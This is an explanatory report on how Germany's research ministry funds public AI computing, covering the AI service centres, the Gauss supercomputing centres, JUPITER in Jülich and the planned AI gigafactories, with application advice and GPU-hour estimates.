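# The German research ministry's funding of AI computing: service centres, JUPITER and the AI gigafactories

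## Who pays for public AI computing in Germany

Germany's federal research ministry pays for computers on which universities, companies and public bodies can develop and run AI. It funds four AI service centres, which offer computing time and advice, and splits the cost of the national supercomputing centres with the federal states (Länder) that host them. It paid a quarter of the cost of JUPITER, the supercomputer in Jülich that opened in September 2025. It has also promised money for an AI gigafactory, a much larger data centre that a mainly private consortium would build and run. The other public funders are the 16 states and the EU, which contributes through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking that buys supercomputers with the participating countries.

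### The research ministry and its budget

In 2025 the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) became the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space (BMFTR). A chancellor's decree of 6 May 2025 moved its responsibility for schools and vocational training to the family ministry. In return, the research ministry took over space, the development of digital technologies and the AI gigafactories from the economics ministry, according to *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 30* (2025) by the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office. A company that wants to bid for a gigafactory therefore deals with the research ministry, even though the project looks more like industrial policy than research.

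The ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation is the third ministry with a stake in AI. It is so new that the government's draft budget for 2027 was the first to give it its own section (industry association Bitkom, 2026). The decree assigned the gigafactories to the research ministry rather than to the digital ministry.

The draft budget for 2027 gives the research ministry €21.97 billion, up from €21.82 billion in 2026. Hausding's (2026) *Forschungsetat für 2027 im Vergleich zum aktuellen Jahr auf gleichem Niveau*, the Bundestag page with these figures, mistakenly has "million" for the first. The Bundestag has since adopted a federal budget of €645 billion, the largest so far (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Bundeshaushalt*, 27 November 2026). The ministry's draft allocation is about 3.4 per cent of that total.

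Very little of this buys computers, and the exact amount is hard to work out. One budget line covers IT infrastructure for AI, and another covers investment in microelectronics and supercomputing. Both belong to a group of seven lines, worth €963 million in the 2026 draft budget, which the ministry classifies as protection of federal IT systems. The classification matters because the constitution lets the government borrow for such spending outside the normal debt limit once it and other security spending together pass 1 per cent of GDP. The Bundesrechnungshof doubts that this classification is correct. The group used to be headed innovation through new technologies, and its aim was to keep German industry competitive.

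More money comes from outside the ministry's own budget, from a special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The fund's budget line for building infrastructure under the Hightech Agenda, the government's technology programme of July 2025, rose from €72 million to €368 million in the 2026 draft. AI is one of six key technologies in that programme, so only part of the line can go to AI computing. The ministry told the auditors that the whole agenda would draw €5.5 billion from this fund and €4.5 billion from the climate fund by the end of the parliamentary term, plus €2 billion a year from the ministry's own budget. The auditors complained that readers of the budget can barely find these sums. The Bundestag's budget committee had the same difficulty with the special fund in 2025 and froze the ministry's money there until it saw detailed plans. The ministry rejected most of the auditors'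 criticisms, though it had agreed on the figures with them.

### Institutional funding and project grants

The ministry pays in two basic ways, according to a government answer to parliament summarised in the Bundestag's *Finanzwirksame Maßnahmen des Forschungsministeriums* (2026). Institutional funding supports an organisation as a whole, year after year, while a project grant pays for a defined piece of work and then ends. The 2026 draft budget proposed €8.1 billion for research institutions and €5.3 billion for projects.

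For anyone who depends on the computing, the difference is mainly in how secure the funding is. The large research organisations, including the Helmholtz Association, to which Forschungszentrum Jülich belongs, have a pact with the federal government and the Länder that raises their funding by 3 per cent a year, subject to the annual budgets. Projects have no such agreement. The 2026 draft budget also required the ministry to save €431 million during the year, wherever it could, and according to the Bundesrechnungshof, project funding regularly contributes the largest part of such savings. The AI service centres depend on project funding. The second funding phase of the centre in Hesse runs until 2027, according to its announcement, *Federal funding for hessian.AI Service Center until 2027*.

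Five AI competence centres, such as the Munich Center for Machine Learning, moved from project grants to institutional funding in 2022. They are university research centres with a different role from the service centres. Their budget line is €50 million a year, and their host Länder contribute half. The auditors' review of them found problems that could also arise in other shared funding. Some Länder count staff they employ towards their half instead of paying cash, and the auditors could not always tell whether this added anything. They also found that the ministry had not assessed the arrangement's value for money until after signing it.

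The Länder share these costs because the German constitution makes universities their responsibility. The federal government needs an agreement with them to fund anything at a university, and the agreement sets each side's share. For university supercomputers and other large research equipment, each side pays half, with no end date. The auditors see a risk that permanent federal funding will lead the Länder to stop raising their own basic funding for universities, or to cut it. The permanent programmes also tie up the ministry's budget, so new demands such as AI need extra money.

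### The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing

The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS) is the association of Germany's three national supercomputing centres. One is at Forschungszentrum Jülich in North Rhine-Westphalia, one is at the University of Stuttgart in Baden-Württemberg, and the third is the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching near Munich, which belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences. The federal government set aside €30 million when the centres signed their founding memorandum, according to CORDIS's *German supercomputing network to be most powerful in Europe*.

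Under the current administrative agreement, the research ministry pays half the cost of expanding the three centres and the host Länder pay the other half, according to the BMBF's supercomputing programme, *Hoch- und Höchstleistungsrechnen für das digitale Zeitalter*. The centres take turns buying new machines and choose different designs so that together they can serve different kinds of work. In November 2020 their three top machines together reached about 130 petaFLOP/s, or 130 million billion calculations per second, and JUPITER alone now reaches more than seven times that.

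The ministry supports operations through a grant called SiVeGCS. In Stuttgart, the grant pays for staff as well as hardware. The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) uses money from the ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg to employ scientists who help users make their programs run faster. This is a sensible use of a supercomputing budget, since a program that runs twice as fast needs only half the computing time.

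Stuttgart's current supercomputer is Hunter, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). It has been running since February 2025 and has a peak speed of 48.1 petaFLOP/s, according to the Gauss-Allianz, the association of German supercomputing centres. An AI supercomputer, also from HPE, is on order for HammerHAI, Germany's first AI factory, a service that helps companies and researchers use a public supercomputer for AI. EuroHPC is paying half of the machine's €55 million budget, which includes installation and maintenance (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The University of Stuttgart's *Contract signed for HammerHAI AI supercomputer* lists the project's German funders as the research ministry and the science ministries of Baden-Württemberg, Bavaria and Lower Saxony. All three Länder have a computing centre in the consortium.

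In June 2022, the research ministry and Bavaria agreed to contribute about €125 million each to an exascale machine in Garching, one that reaches a billion billion calculations per second. According to Freistaat Bayern's *Rund 250 Millionen Euro von Freistaat und Bund für bayerischen Supercomputer* (2022), the Garching centre would develop the design with technology companies, build prototypes by 2023 and then decide on the final machine, rather than order a finished design. All three Gauss sites were to expand to exascale, starting with Jülich.

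Demand for time on these machines exceeds supply, so scientists compete for it by submitting proposals, which reviewers judge on scientific quality. Many projects do not need a machine of this class, and the university centres of the NHR Alliance, one tier down, serve them. The federal government and the Länder together give the alliance up to €62.5 million a year, according to its *NHR Funding*. Below that tier, most universities run smaller computers of their own.

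### Four levels of provision

Users who need a machine specifically for AI will mostly find four kinds of offer. Three already exist, and the fourth, the gigafactory, is still a plan. The best guide to its size is a candidate site in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, where the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a data centre for about €11 billion. The data centre will have a 200-megawatt power connection and room for up to 100,000 AI chips. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Ländermaßnahmen*, a list of AI measures by the Länder, includes the project and mentions the bid to make Lübbenau a gigafactory site.

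| Level | Who pays | Size | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI service centre | Research ministry, through project grants | A GPU cluster; the one in Hesse uses Nvidia H100s | Start-ups and smaller companies above all |
| National supercomputer | Research ministry and host Land, half each; for JUPITER also EuroHPC | Hunter: 48.1 petaFLOP/s; JUPITER: 1 exaFLOP/s | Researchers with large computing projects; industry too |
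| AI factory | For HammerHAI's machine, half EuroHPC and half German funders | HammerHAI: a €55 million machine; the Jülich factory uses JUPITER | Start-ups and smaller companies first, then researchers |
| AI gigafactory | A mainly private consortium; the EU and member states buy computing time | Up to 100,000 AI chips at the Lübbenau site | Developers of very large models |

The levels overlap. HLRS explains that HammerHAI's machine is mainly for start-ups and smaller companies, but scientists will also use it, and that EuroHPC and the German side will each allocate computing time in proportion to what they paid. Each paid half, so each should have roughly half the time to allocate.

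### How to size a job

Users can't tell from the sizes in the table whether a particular job would fit, because these are in euros, chips and calculations per second. Converting the job into GPU-hours helps. A GPU is the type of processor on which most AI models train and run, and one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

The starting point is the number of calculations. For a language model, training takes about

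6 × N × D

calculations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads in training). The six has a simple origin. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two calculations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. The rule ignores some of the work that very long texts cause. For models that switch on only part of their parameters for each token, N should count just the active ones.

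The next step is to divide by the speed of a GPU. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 989 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is a thousand billion calculations per second) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real jobs run slower because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other GPUs. Untuned code can fall far below the peak, but a well-tuned run might reach 40 per cent of it, or about 400 teraFLOP/s, which is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour.

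Take a model with 7 billion parameters and a training text of one trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² calculations

(4.2 × 10²²) ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 29,000 GPU-hours

On 64 GPUs that is about 19 days. Most companies, however, want to adapt an existing model to their own documents, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Adapting the same model with 100 million tokens takes about three GPU-hours. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours, or six months on 1,000 GPUs. A service centre can be the right place for the three-hour job, but the six-month job belongs on a machine with thousands of GPUs.

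The formula covers one successful run, but almost everyone needs more than one, so applicants should add a generous margin for tests and failures. Memory can also be a tighter limit than computing time. Adjusting every parameter of the 7-billion-parameter model with the usual method takes roughly 112 gigabytes, and a standard H100 has only 80. The three-hour job would therefore need at least two GPUs, or a lighter method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

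### Why the advertised speeds do not compare

Supercomputing centres and AI companies both quote FLOP/s, but usually at different levels of numerical precision. The traditional ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. A climate simulation needs this precision because each step builds on the one before, and small rounding errors could otherwise grow and spoil the result. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, so AI developers mostly train in 16 bits and sometimes in 8. Shorter numbers use less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process many more of them at once.

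The H100 chip has a peak speed of 67 teraFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 989 in 16-bit and 1,979 in 8-bit. Manufacturers often double the 16-bit and 8-bit figures by assuming that half of the model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, which the chip can skip, though most training runs do not have this pattern. The same machine can therefore count as 1 exaFLOP/s in a supercomputer ranking and as nearly 60 in an advertisement for AI.

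The ratio between the two figures also varies by chip. Nvidia's B200, a later model, is slower than the H100 in 64-bit arithmetic but more than twice as fast in 16-bit. A centre that replaced each H100 with a B200 would fall in the traditional ranking but train models faster. The calculation above should use the 16-bit peak without the allowance for zeros, multiplied by the share of that peak that the user's own code reaches. The 64-bit ranking is a weak guide even for 64-bit work. According to the research ministry's programme, a machine's result on the standard test is a poor indicator of its speed in a given application, which depends above all on how well the software suits the hardware.

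## Getting computing time and advice from an AI service centre

The research ministry set up the four AI service centres in November 2022 to make computing infrastructure and AI expertise easier to get and to help AI spread from research into practice, according to *New Joint Project*, an announcement by L3S, a research centre in Hannover that belongs to one of them. Kunkel (2025) writes in *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland* that the centres' shared mission is to study how AI methods scale up and how they run on unusual hardware, carry out free pilot projects, and enable start-ups and smaller companies to develop AI themselves.

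The centres' partners are regional, but the centres accept users from all over Germany. The ministry probably spread the money over four groups because much of the staff and infrastructure already existed, for example at the computing centres in Aachen and Jülich. Each group also has its own speciality. *KI-Servicezentrum Berlin-Brandenburg*, by Karl and Kohlmeyer, describes these. The drawback is that the four groups have to coordinate, which Kunkel, speaking for one of them, calls important but difficult.

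| Centre | Lead and partners | Speciality | Main GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISSKI | University of Göttingen, with the computing centre GWDG, Leibniz University Hannover, two university hospitals, the health-care institute aQua and Fraunhofer IEE in Kassel | Sensitive data and critical infrastructure, mainly medicine and energy | 252 A100s and some H100s for training; 84 H100s for running finished models |
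| WestAI | University of Bonn, with Aachen, Jülich, Dortmund, Paderborn and three Fraunhofer institutes | Large models, and models that combine text, images and sound | 124 H100s |
| hessian.AISC | hessian.AI, Hesse's AI research centre, in Darmstadt | Models that people can explain and adapt to new settings | 632 A100s, 280 H100s |
| KI-Servicezentrum Berlin-Brandenburg | Hasso Plattner Institute (HPI), Potsdam | Training, advice and the use of AI in business and society | 64 H100s, 50 smaller GPUs |

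The A100 preceded the H100 and has about a third of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The Hessian cluster looks by far the largest, but outside users share it with hessian.AI's own professors and research groups, and the state of Hesse also pays for part of the work.

All four centres have funding until 2027. KISSKI began with €17 million for three years, and Kunkel gives €23 million up to December 2027, so the extension seems to have added about €6 million. The University of Göttingen's undated project page, *KISSKI*, still gives December 2026 as the end date, probably because it predates the extension. WestAI's first grant ran until December 2025, according to RWTH Aachen University's *Verbundprojekt* (2025). The university announced in *Extension of the WestAI Service Center Until 2027* (2026) that the centre will continue until the end of 2027. Neither this announcement nor *Federal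 funding for hessian.AI Service Center until 2027* gives the amount. The evidence for Berlin-Brandenburg is a ministry statement about the whole programme, republished by the industry network Silicon Saxony as *BMFTR* (2025). HPI was still inviting proposals for computing time in its *Call for Project Proposals*, with a deadline of 15 September 2026.

### Choosing a centre

Organisations with medical records or other sensitive data should start with KISSKI. Its computer has a separate part for such data, according to KISSKI's *Offers for other sectors*. GWDG's certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security, covers its supercomputing. A business that has an idea but nobody to develop it may get more from HPI. HPI's latest round of pilot projects runs from October 2026 to January 2027. Each project has a month to prepare its data and access, then two months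 in which the centre's staff help build a prototype two or three days a week.

WestAI is the simplest choice for a team that can do the work itself and mainly needs H100s. hessian.AISC suits groups that already have results to show. According to its *Computing infrastructure*, medium and large projects need an earlier proof of concept, studies or publications, while small projects need only a complete project description with some scientific value and a suitable team. The centre accepts companies and institutions, but not private individuals.

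Anyone unsure whether AI suits their problem can get advice before asking for computing time. KISSKI holds an online introduction on the last Wednesday of every month, and no registration is needed. WestAI's first consultation covers whether an idea is feasible, what data it needs and what to do next, according to the Heinz Nixdorf Institute's *WestAI*. HPI asks people applying for pilot projects to come to its consultation hour first.

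### Applying

KISSKI publishes the clearest rules. An applicant opens an account with the Academic Cloud, a login service that many universities share, then chooses a service from the catalogue and fills in a form. According to GWDG's *KISSKI Application Process*, the form asks for:

- a short description of the project and its duration
- the period in which the computing will take place
- the number of GPU-hours
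- the number of files and their total size

KISSKI can approve requests below 25,000 GPU-hours almost immediately. It checks larger ones more thoroughly, and the limit is 50,000 per project. A project can last a year and be extended once, by up to another year, without a new application. Staff can spend up to a week helping each project, but their help takes longer to arrange because someone has to be free.

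KISSKI's machines have four GPUs each, and all four count towards the total GPU-hours. Reserving a machine for a week uses 672 GPU-hours, even if the user's program runs on only one GPU.

Applicants to WestAI submit a one-page description of their project and its technical needs through JARDS, an online system for computing-time applications, and choose between Aachen and Jülich. A board then formally reviews the application and decides, according to slides by WestAI's Arnold. Each project can receive up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and start-ups and smaller companies can get help with the application, according to the University of Bonn's *Easy Access to Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

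In Hesse, the centre's own team decides on projects that need no more than 30 GPUs for less than two months. Anything bigger goes to a scientific advisory board and takes longer. The first approval is for three months, after which the centre considers whether to allocate more, up to 12 months. It publishes a summary of each project on its website, so applicants should leave trade secrets out of the summary. At HPI, a steering committee decides on proposals for computing time, and applications for pilot projects open every three months. The criteria for pilots include how ready the organisation is for AI and whether the project serves the common good.

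### What is free

Most of the help is free to users while the ministry's funding lasts. KISSKI offers free computing and advice to researchers and, according to its *Target group start-ups and SMEs*, to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. Larger companies should ask KISSKI which terms apply to them. HPI also covers the electricity. WestAI provides between 1,000 and 10,000 free GPU-hours, depending on the purpose. The Heinz Nixdorf Institute, one of WestAI's partners, says the offer includes commercial use, but Arnold's slides limit it to research and prototyping. A company with a commercial project should therefore ask WestAI to confirm the terms in writing.

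The centres have to buy access to commercial language models. KISSKI's chat service, Chat AI, runs open models on its own GPUs and passes requests for models such as ChatGPT to outside providers. In April 2025, the price for organisations that needed a contract started at €250 a month before tax, and heavier use cost extra (Boehme, *Die KI-Services der GWDG*, 2025). GWDG subsidised these models for its own members, and demand later made this expensive. It switched off one costly model, Claude Opus 4.6, in April 2026 (KISSKI, *Recent News*) and capped each organisation's use of all external models from 25 May (GWDG, *Introduction of usage restrictions for external AI models*, 2026).

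Free computing time for a company can also count as a state subsidy. EU state-aid rules generally stop public bodies from giving selected companies an advantage over their competitors, with exceptions for small amounts and some kinds of innovation support. Under the exception for small amounts, known as de minimis aid, a company can receive up to €300,000 over three years within one member state. At an assumed market price of €2.50 per GPU-hour, WestAI's maximum is worth €25,000 and KISSKI's €125,000, so a start-up with several other grants could reach the limit. Another exception covers advice and support services for small and medium-sized companies, which may be why KISSKI's free offer names them and not large companies. Boehme lists subsidy law as an issue for providers rather than users, but a company still has reason to ask how the centre will classify and value the help, since this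 could reduce the aid it can accept elsewhere.

### Conditions on data and results

HPI's *Nutzungsbedingungen für die IT-Landschaft des KI-Servicezentrums Berlin-Brandenburg* (2024) sets out the most detailed conditions. Users may train models and test prototypes on the cluster but may not run a live product on it. HPI recommends artificial test data. Anyone who uses real business data must first anonymise it or replace identifying details with codes, and must not give HPI the key to those codes. Users are liable if personal data leaks because they skipped this step. HPI does not guarantee that the cluster will be available, and either side can end the contract with six weeks' notice.

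Users own their inventions and trained models and may sell them later. HPI may use them for research and teaching. If neither the user nor the user's employer applies for a patent or similar protection, they must offer the rights to HPI at a market price. Users must also submit a final report and send HPI any planned publication two weeks before its review.

HPI's short summary for users requires them to publish their results, including any new code, datasets and models. But the full terms require a report and, on request, a presentation, and they protect confidential information for ten years. A company that wants to keep its model private should settle whether it must publish the model before starting the project.

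KISSKI is more open to personal data. Organisations that use Chat AI can sign a data-processing agreement, which data protection law requires when one organisation handles personal data for another. The browser-based service stores conversations only on the user's own device. Requests to commercial models leave GWDG's systems, so these safeguards are a good reason to choose the open models that run in Göttingen and Hannover. In Hesse, applicants must confirm that their results are not subject to EU export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

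### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to adapt an open language model with 8 billion parameters to its own field, using 1 billion tokens of text. That is about 750 million English words, or 7,500 long books. With the rule of six calculations per parameter and token, the job takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations

At the hourly rate used earlier for an H100, based on 400 trillion calculations per second, that is

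(4.8 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 33 GPU-hours

Eight GPUs would finish in just over four hours if the company trained all the parameters in a single pass through the text, with well-tuned code and no mistakes. The usual training method needs about 128 gigabytes of memory for this model, plus working space. Eight H100s have more than enough. One of HPI's machines has eight, but the job would need two machines at WestAI, where each has four.

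If tests and failures bring the total to 20 runs, they would take about 670 GPU-hours, still less than the smallest free allocation at WestAI. On A100s, at the same share of peak speed, each run would take about 107 GPU-hours and all 20 about 2,100, less than a tenth of what KISSKI can approve almost immediately. Any of the four centres has enough computing power for a job of this size, and preparing the text will probably take far longer than the training.

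Training from scratch takes far more computing time. The 7-billion-parameter model in the previous section needs 29,000 GPU-hours on H100s, nearly three times WestAI's limit. The run would fit within KISSKI's limit on H100s but far exceed it on A100s, where it would take about 93,000 GPU-hours.

### What the centres have delivered

KISSKI has published the largest numbers. By September 2025, its AI services had more than 700,000 users at over 400 institutions, according to Kunkel. These users type questions into services such as Chat AI in a browser or connect their own software, rather than train models, and on average each sent about one request a day. Kunkel also counts 1,000 use cases, but describes them as "supported" in one place and as implemented in another. A supported use case could have received only an hour of advice, while an implemented one implies a working application.

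hessian.AISC held 18 live training courses in 2025 and lists 38 publications, a total that includes 12 models. WestAI's hardware saw significant growth in use during its first phase, according to RWTH Aachen University's *WestAI* (2025), a report on a meeting of the partners that gives no figures. The ministry called the first phase a complete success when it announced the second, also without figures.

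All of this evidence comes from the centres, their partners and the ministry that funds them. It shows that people use the services, but an independent evaluation would need to compare the GPU-hours users received with what they produced, and estimate how many companies would have gone ahead without free help.

KISSKI lists a project by the company Nuancebit, which uses the centre's computers to train software that detects drones near prisons and critical infrastructure. In another project, the Bavarian district of Oberallgäu uses a method from Fraunhofer IEE to find solar panels in aerial photographs for its climate work. L3S trained two openly licensed models on KISSKI's machines for the ellamind summarizer project. One summarises long texts in a way readers can check, and the other labels documents in several languages. HPI staff developed a tool that turns official German into easy-to-read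 language, and worked with a tutoring organisation on software that writes maths problems.

### Queues, old chips and short grants

The centres are small. WestAI's 124 GPUs could supply about 1.09 million GPU-hours a year running nonstop, enough for 108 projects at the full 10,000 hours, but the partners also need time for their own research. HPI asks users not to monopolise its cluster and may suspend those who do. hessian.AISC allocates GPUs according to availability. Large projects can move to larger facilities, since WestAI and hessian.AISC also take part in the JUPITER AI Factory, and KISSKI's catalogue already includes a training platform for HammerHAI.

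Staff can be scarcer than GPUs. KISSKI takes longer to arrange advice than to approve a small computing project, and a company that misses one of HPI's application rounds has to wait for the next. According to Boehme, five people developed, ran and supported KISSKI's platform for finished models in April 2025. Kunkel estimates that turning a prototype into a reliable service takes more than ten times the effort of building the prototype.

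The hardware is also getting old. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and it still makes up more than two-thirds of the GPUs in Hesse and most of KISSKI's training capacity. Both centres have added H100s, and KISSKI also has chips from AMD, Intel and others, partly to avoid depending on Nvidia. An A100 is slow but usable for the fine-tuning job above, though it is a poor choice for a large model with a deadline.

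Funding is a more serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on a centre for years. A one-year KISSKI project that starts in January 2027 will end just as the grant does, and the usual extension would need money that nobody has yet promised. GWDG has begun moving its AI services from the KISSKI research project into its regular offering, which is why it introduced the limits on external models. This may keep the chat service going, but it does not guarantee free GPU-hours for training.

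Kunkel argues that a permanent service would be affordable, and estimates that Chat AI for all 3.6 million students and staff at German universities would cost €28.8 million over six years, or about €1.33 per person a year. The estimate looks low, because the €18 million for hardware would have to cover 1,440 GPUs and the servers around them. That is €12,500 per GPU, and an H100 alone has usually cost about twice as much.

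## Building JUPITER and getting time on it

A job that is too big for a service centre may fit on JUPITER, which has about 190 times as many GPUs as WestAI. Researchers, public bodies and companies can apply. But the usual terms are those of a scientific supercomputer, so reviewers choose the projects and users have to publish their results.

### From the choice of Jülich to the opening

EuroHPC chose Jülich in June 2022 as the site of Europe's first exascale computer, according to the state government's press release *Der schnellste Computer Europas steht in Nordrhein-Westfalen* (Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2025). Eviden, a French supercomputer maker, and ParTec, a German company, won the contract in October 2023. EuroHPC JU (2023) announced a design with two parts. The larger one, the Booster, would run on Nvidia GPUs, and the smaller one would use ordinary processors (CPUs) designed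 in Europe.

Construction began in December 2023, according to insideHPC's *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER* (2025). Jülich put up about 50 container modules on 2,300 square metres instead of a conventional building. The computer was installed between January and May 2025, and its 125 racks fill seven double containers, according to slides by Forschungszentrum Jülich. Chancellor Friedrich Merz opened JUPITER on 5 September 2025.

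The official statements that day said JUPITER had taken less than two years, a record time. This is true of the construction, but 39 months had passed since Jülich was chosen. The statements were also slightly early in calling JUPITER the first European machine to exceed 1 exaFLOP/s. At the time, the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, listed it at about 0.79 exaFLOP/s, from a test on 79 per cent of the nodes. JUPITER passed 1 exaFLOP/s in the November 2025 list.

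### What the €500 million paid for

EuroHPC owns JUPITER and paid half of the €500 million. The research ministry and North Rhine-Westphalia paid €125 million each, through the Gauss Centre.

About €273 million of the total went to Eviden and ParTec for hardware, software and services. That is roughly €11,600 for each of the 23,536 GPUs, including the servers and network. An H100 alone usually sells for about twice as much, so EuroHPC probably got a large volume discount. The figure is therefore not a good basis for budgeting at a university buying a few dozen GPUs.

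The other €227 million is for power, cooling and operating staff. Jülich planned for about 17 megawatts under full load. If JUPITER drew that all year, it would use about 149 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost €22 million at an assumed 15 cents each. Over five years, electricity could account for about half of the €227 million.

Water cools JUPITER, entering at about 36°C and leaving at more than 40°C. That is warm enough to heat buildings, and Jülich plans to connect the machine to its campus heating network.

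### The GPUs

The Booster has 5,884 nodes, or individual computers, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips. A GH200 combines a 72-core CPU with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. The GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100, according to Jülich's slides in RIKEN R-CCS's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025).

According to the same slides, a GPU reads its own memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second. Two GPUs in the same node exchange data at 300 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Between nodes, each GPU has a connection of 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second. A program that constantly sends data between nodes will leave chips idle, so developers of training code try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a node. The network divides the Booster into 25 groups of about 235 nodes. Nodes within a group can all communicate at full speed, so a job on up to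 about 900 GPUs is best placed in a single group.

JUPITER's launch statements advertised an AI speed of more than 40 exaFLOP/s, while EuroHPC JU's *JUPITER* (2025) gives up to 80. The higher figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and includes the speedup from skipping zeros. In ordinary 16-bit training, the peak is about 23 exaFLOP/s, and well-tuned code might reach 9.

JUPITER is fifth in the TOP500 of November 2026 and still the fastest EuroHPC machine, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It was fourth when it opened. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* puts it 17th in the efficiency ranking of June 2026, so Hendrik Wüst, the state's premier, went too far when he called it the most energy-efficient supercomputer in the world at the opening ceremony. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*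 makes the narrower and more reasonable claim that it is the most efficient in the exascale class.

### The late European processors

The CPU part is for programs that gain nothing from GPUs, and for preparing data before a GPU job or processing the results afterwards. Jülich planned more than 1,300 nodes, each with two Rhea1 processors from the French company SiPearl. Rhea1 has fast memory inside the processor package, which helps programs that spend most of their time fetching data.

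SiPearl wanted to have its Rhea1 processor ready in 2021, so it will be five years late by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running*. The first samples reached Bull, the supercomputer maker that was formerly part of Eviden, in September 2026. Bull is still developing the unit that will hold them, according to ServerNews' *SiPearl поставила первые образцы европейского серверного процессора Rhea1 для суперкомпьютера JUPITER* (2026), which cites the company's press release.

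Jülich has apparently stopped waiting for enough Rhea1 processors for every node. According to Rißka's *Deutscher Supercomputer*, a September 2026 article on the technology site ComputerBase, only 162 nodes will have the 80-core Rhea1. Another 582 will have AMD's Epyc 9655, an American processor with 96 cores, so AMD would supply about four-fifths of the cores. Rißka expects all these nodes to be in service in 2027.

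These node counts need confirmation from Jülich or EuroHPC. EuroHPC's supercomputer list still includes only Rhea1, as did Jülich's slides from December 2025. According to ServerNews, Bull's announcement confirms the delivery but doesn't give the number of nodes.

The delay hardly matters to AI users, because even the original CPU part would have added only about 5 petaFLOP/s, or half a per cent of the Booster's speed. It matters more to scientists whose programs run only on CPUs. According to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Farewell, JUWELS Cluster!* (2026), Jülich shut down an older machine, built mainly from CPUs, on 5 November 2026. Its successor was not yet complete.

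### Applying for time

EuroHPC and the Gauss Centre allocate JUPITER's time jointly. Applicants from science, the public sector and industry anywhere in Europe can use EuroHPC's access calls. Researchers in Germany can also apply through the Gauss Centre. If the time were divided in proportion to funding, as at HammerHAI, EuroHPC and Germany would each get half, or about 103 million GPU-hours a year with the machine running nonstop.

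Reviewers judge the proposals on scientific grounds. Astrid Lambrecht, who heads Forschungszentrum Jülich, said in the Helmholtz Association interview *New exascale computer* that companies can apply in the same way as universities, but that their projects must be innovative and they must publish the results.

A company that can't accept this may be able to pay for time instead. EuroHPC refers anyone interested in doing so to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which runs JUPITER. It lists no prices, so the company should ask early about the price and the waiting time.

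Before applying, a team should measure how fast its own code runs on a few similar GPUs. A service centre with H100s is a good place to do this. The team can then give reviewers an estimate of GPU-hours that they can check, and see whether the program still runs efficiently on several nodes instead of one. The Jülich centre also accepts applications for test projects on its supercomputers. Applicants can look for work similar to their own in EuroHPC's published list of accepted projects.

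### The AI factories in Jülich and Stuttgart

The JUPITER AI Factory is meant to make the supercomputer usable for companies that have never written a proposal for computing time. EuroHPC selected it in March 2025, and it has about €55 million. WestAI and hessian.AISC are partners in the AI Factory, so a company that already works with either can ask its advisers there about moving up to JUPITER. EuroHPC's AI factories offer free, individual support to start-ups and smaller companies.

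The factory will also buy a new module called JARVIS for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A supercomputer is badly suited to this because its jobs wait in a queue, run for hours or days and then end, while a company's customers expect an answer within seconds at any time of day. JARVIS is to be a smaller cloud platform beside JUPITER, so that a company could train a model on JUPITER and then run it on JARVIS instead of having to move it elsewhere.

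In 2026 the factory also began working with Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. According to Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs*, this will extend its infrastructure and services.

The factory still seems to be at an early stage. It announced its new website and a survey of start-ups only in September 2026, a year after JUPITER opened (Jülich Supercomputing Centre, *JAIF News*, 2026).

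HammerHAI, led from Stuttgart, is Germany's other AI factory and focuses on manufacturing and engineering. It will have its own machine, designed for AI from the start, whereas the Jülich factory shares JUPITER with climate scientists and physicists. The HammerHAI machine, at €55 million, is far smaller than JUPITER. That matters little to a company that wants to adapt a model or train a modest one, but Jülich is the better choice for a job that needs thousands of GPUs at once.

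### Training a large model on JUPITER

Take the model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens from the first section. By the rule of six calculations per parameter and token, training it takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Assume that each of the 23,536 GPUs manages 400 trillion calculations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak. Together they manage 9.4 × 10¹⁸ per second, and the run takes

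(6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (9.4 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 670,000 seconds

or just under eight days. The real time would be longer. Among so many chips some will probably fail during the week, and each failure can send the job back to its last saved state. The share of time that GPUs spend waiting for each other also tends to grow with their number, so 40 per cent is optimistic for the whole machine.

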